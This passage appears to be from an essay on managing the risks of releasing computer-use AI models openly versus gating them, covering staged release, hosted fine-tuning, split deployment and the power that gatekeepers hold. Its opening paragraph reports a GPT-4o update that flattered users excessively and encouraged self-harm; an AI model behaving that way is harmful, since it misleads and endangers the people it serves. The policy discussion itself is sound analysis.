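*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after people found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its downloadable model, which had more than three million downloads a month. Even when a developer can reverse a step, it can't recall accounts already opened or recordings already saved.

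With hosted fine-tuning, a developer could offer a model trained without GUI data, let customers add their own trajectories, and see how much training it takes to restore the ability. Thinking Machines acknowledges that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than an ordinary API, though less than open weights.

Preventing misuse at this stage conflicts with learning from it. If the developer rejects every upload that contains GUI trajectories, it won't find out what people would do with the open weights. For this reason, Casper and colleagues expect a developer that uses fine-tuning as a step towards open release to leave customers' data mostly unrestricted. A sensible compromise would be to allow the training but test each resulting model on mock sign-up and checkout pages before its owner can use it on real websites.

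OpenAI has shown that a company can withdraw self-serve fine-tuning, though slowly. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start training jobs after 6 January 2027. OpenAI will keep running the customised models until it retires their base models. It does not attribute the closure to misuse.

Few developers of open models seem to release them in stages. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. They also discuss split deployment, in which users download part of a model and the rest stays on the developer's servers. This would let the developer keep some control, but the constant communication slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

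Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next step. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to develop common risk thresholds, so that a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. Common thresholds would help with a problem they describe, where one company restricts a model while another freely releases a similarly capable one.

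Their proposal is designed for catastrophic risks, and fake accounts would probably not reach its thresholds. Verified downloads would also be a poor fit for computer use, because the people who need it are mostly office workers and small businesses, few of whom would qualify as credentialed researchers.

### Who controls the gate

Gating lets a few companies decide who can automate work on a computer and for what purposes. They can also withdraw access later, as OpenAI did when it gave customers of computer-use-preview three months' notice before shutting it down. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 blog post, compares owning an open model to being a free farmer and renting a closed one to being a corporate serf. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, only a few laboratories would know how to train and adapt such systems.

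The dispute over the Doubao phone somewhat supports the objection. The companies whose apps blocked it cited security, but Sacks reports that the phone's defenders thought these established companies were protecting their traffic and data from a competitor. Both motives may have been real, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each one mattered. A company that controls access can use a genuine risk of fraud as a reason to exclude a rival.

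One reply is that a developer can gate access without keeping total control. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt a model to their own work, and a developer could publish its rules and let people appeal bans. These measures would make the gate fairer, but the company would still control it. Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral on open weights, concedes that people could avoid dependence on large companies without open weights, but considers the ways to do so fewer and harder.

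A stronger reply for computer use is that capable open agents already exist. Someone turned away by OpenAI or Anthropic can download Kimi K2.6 or Qwen-CUA, if they can afford to run it. Gating a closed model therefore takes away much less freedom than it would if no alternative existed, but it also prevents less abuse.

Withholding GUI data from open models can concentrate power. If only closed models were skilled at computer use, anyone who wanted an agent to operate a computer would have to rent one from a large company. If people could restore the skill to open models cheaply, this would be less of a problem, but withholding the data would also protect much less against misuse.
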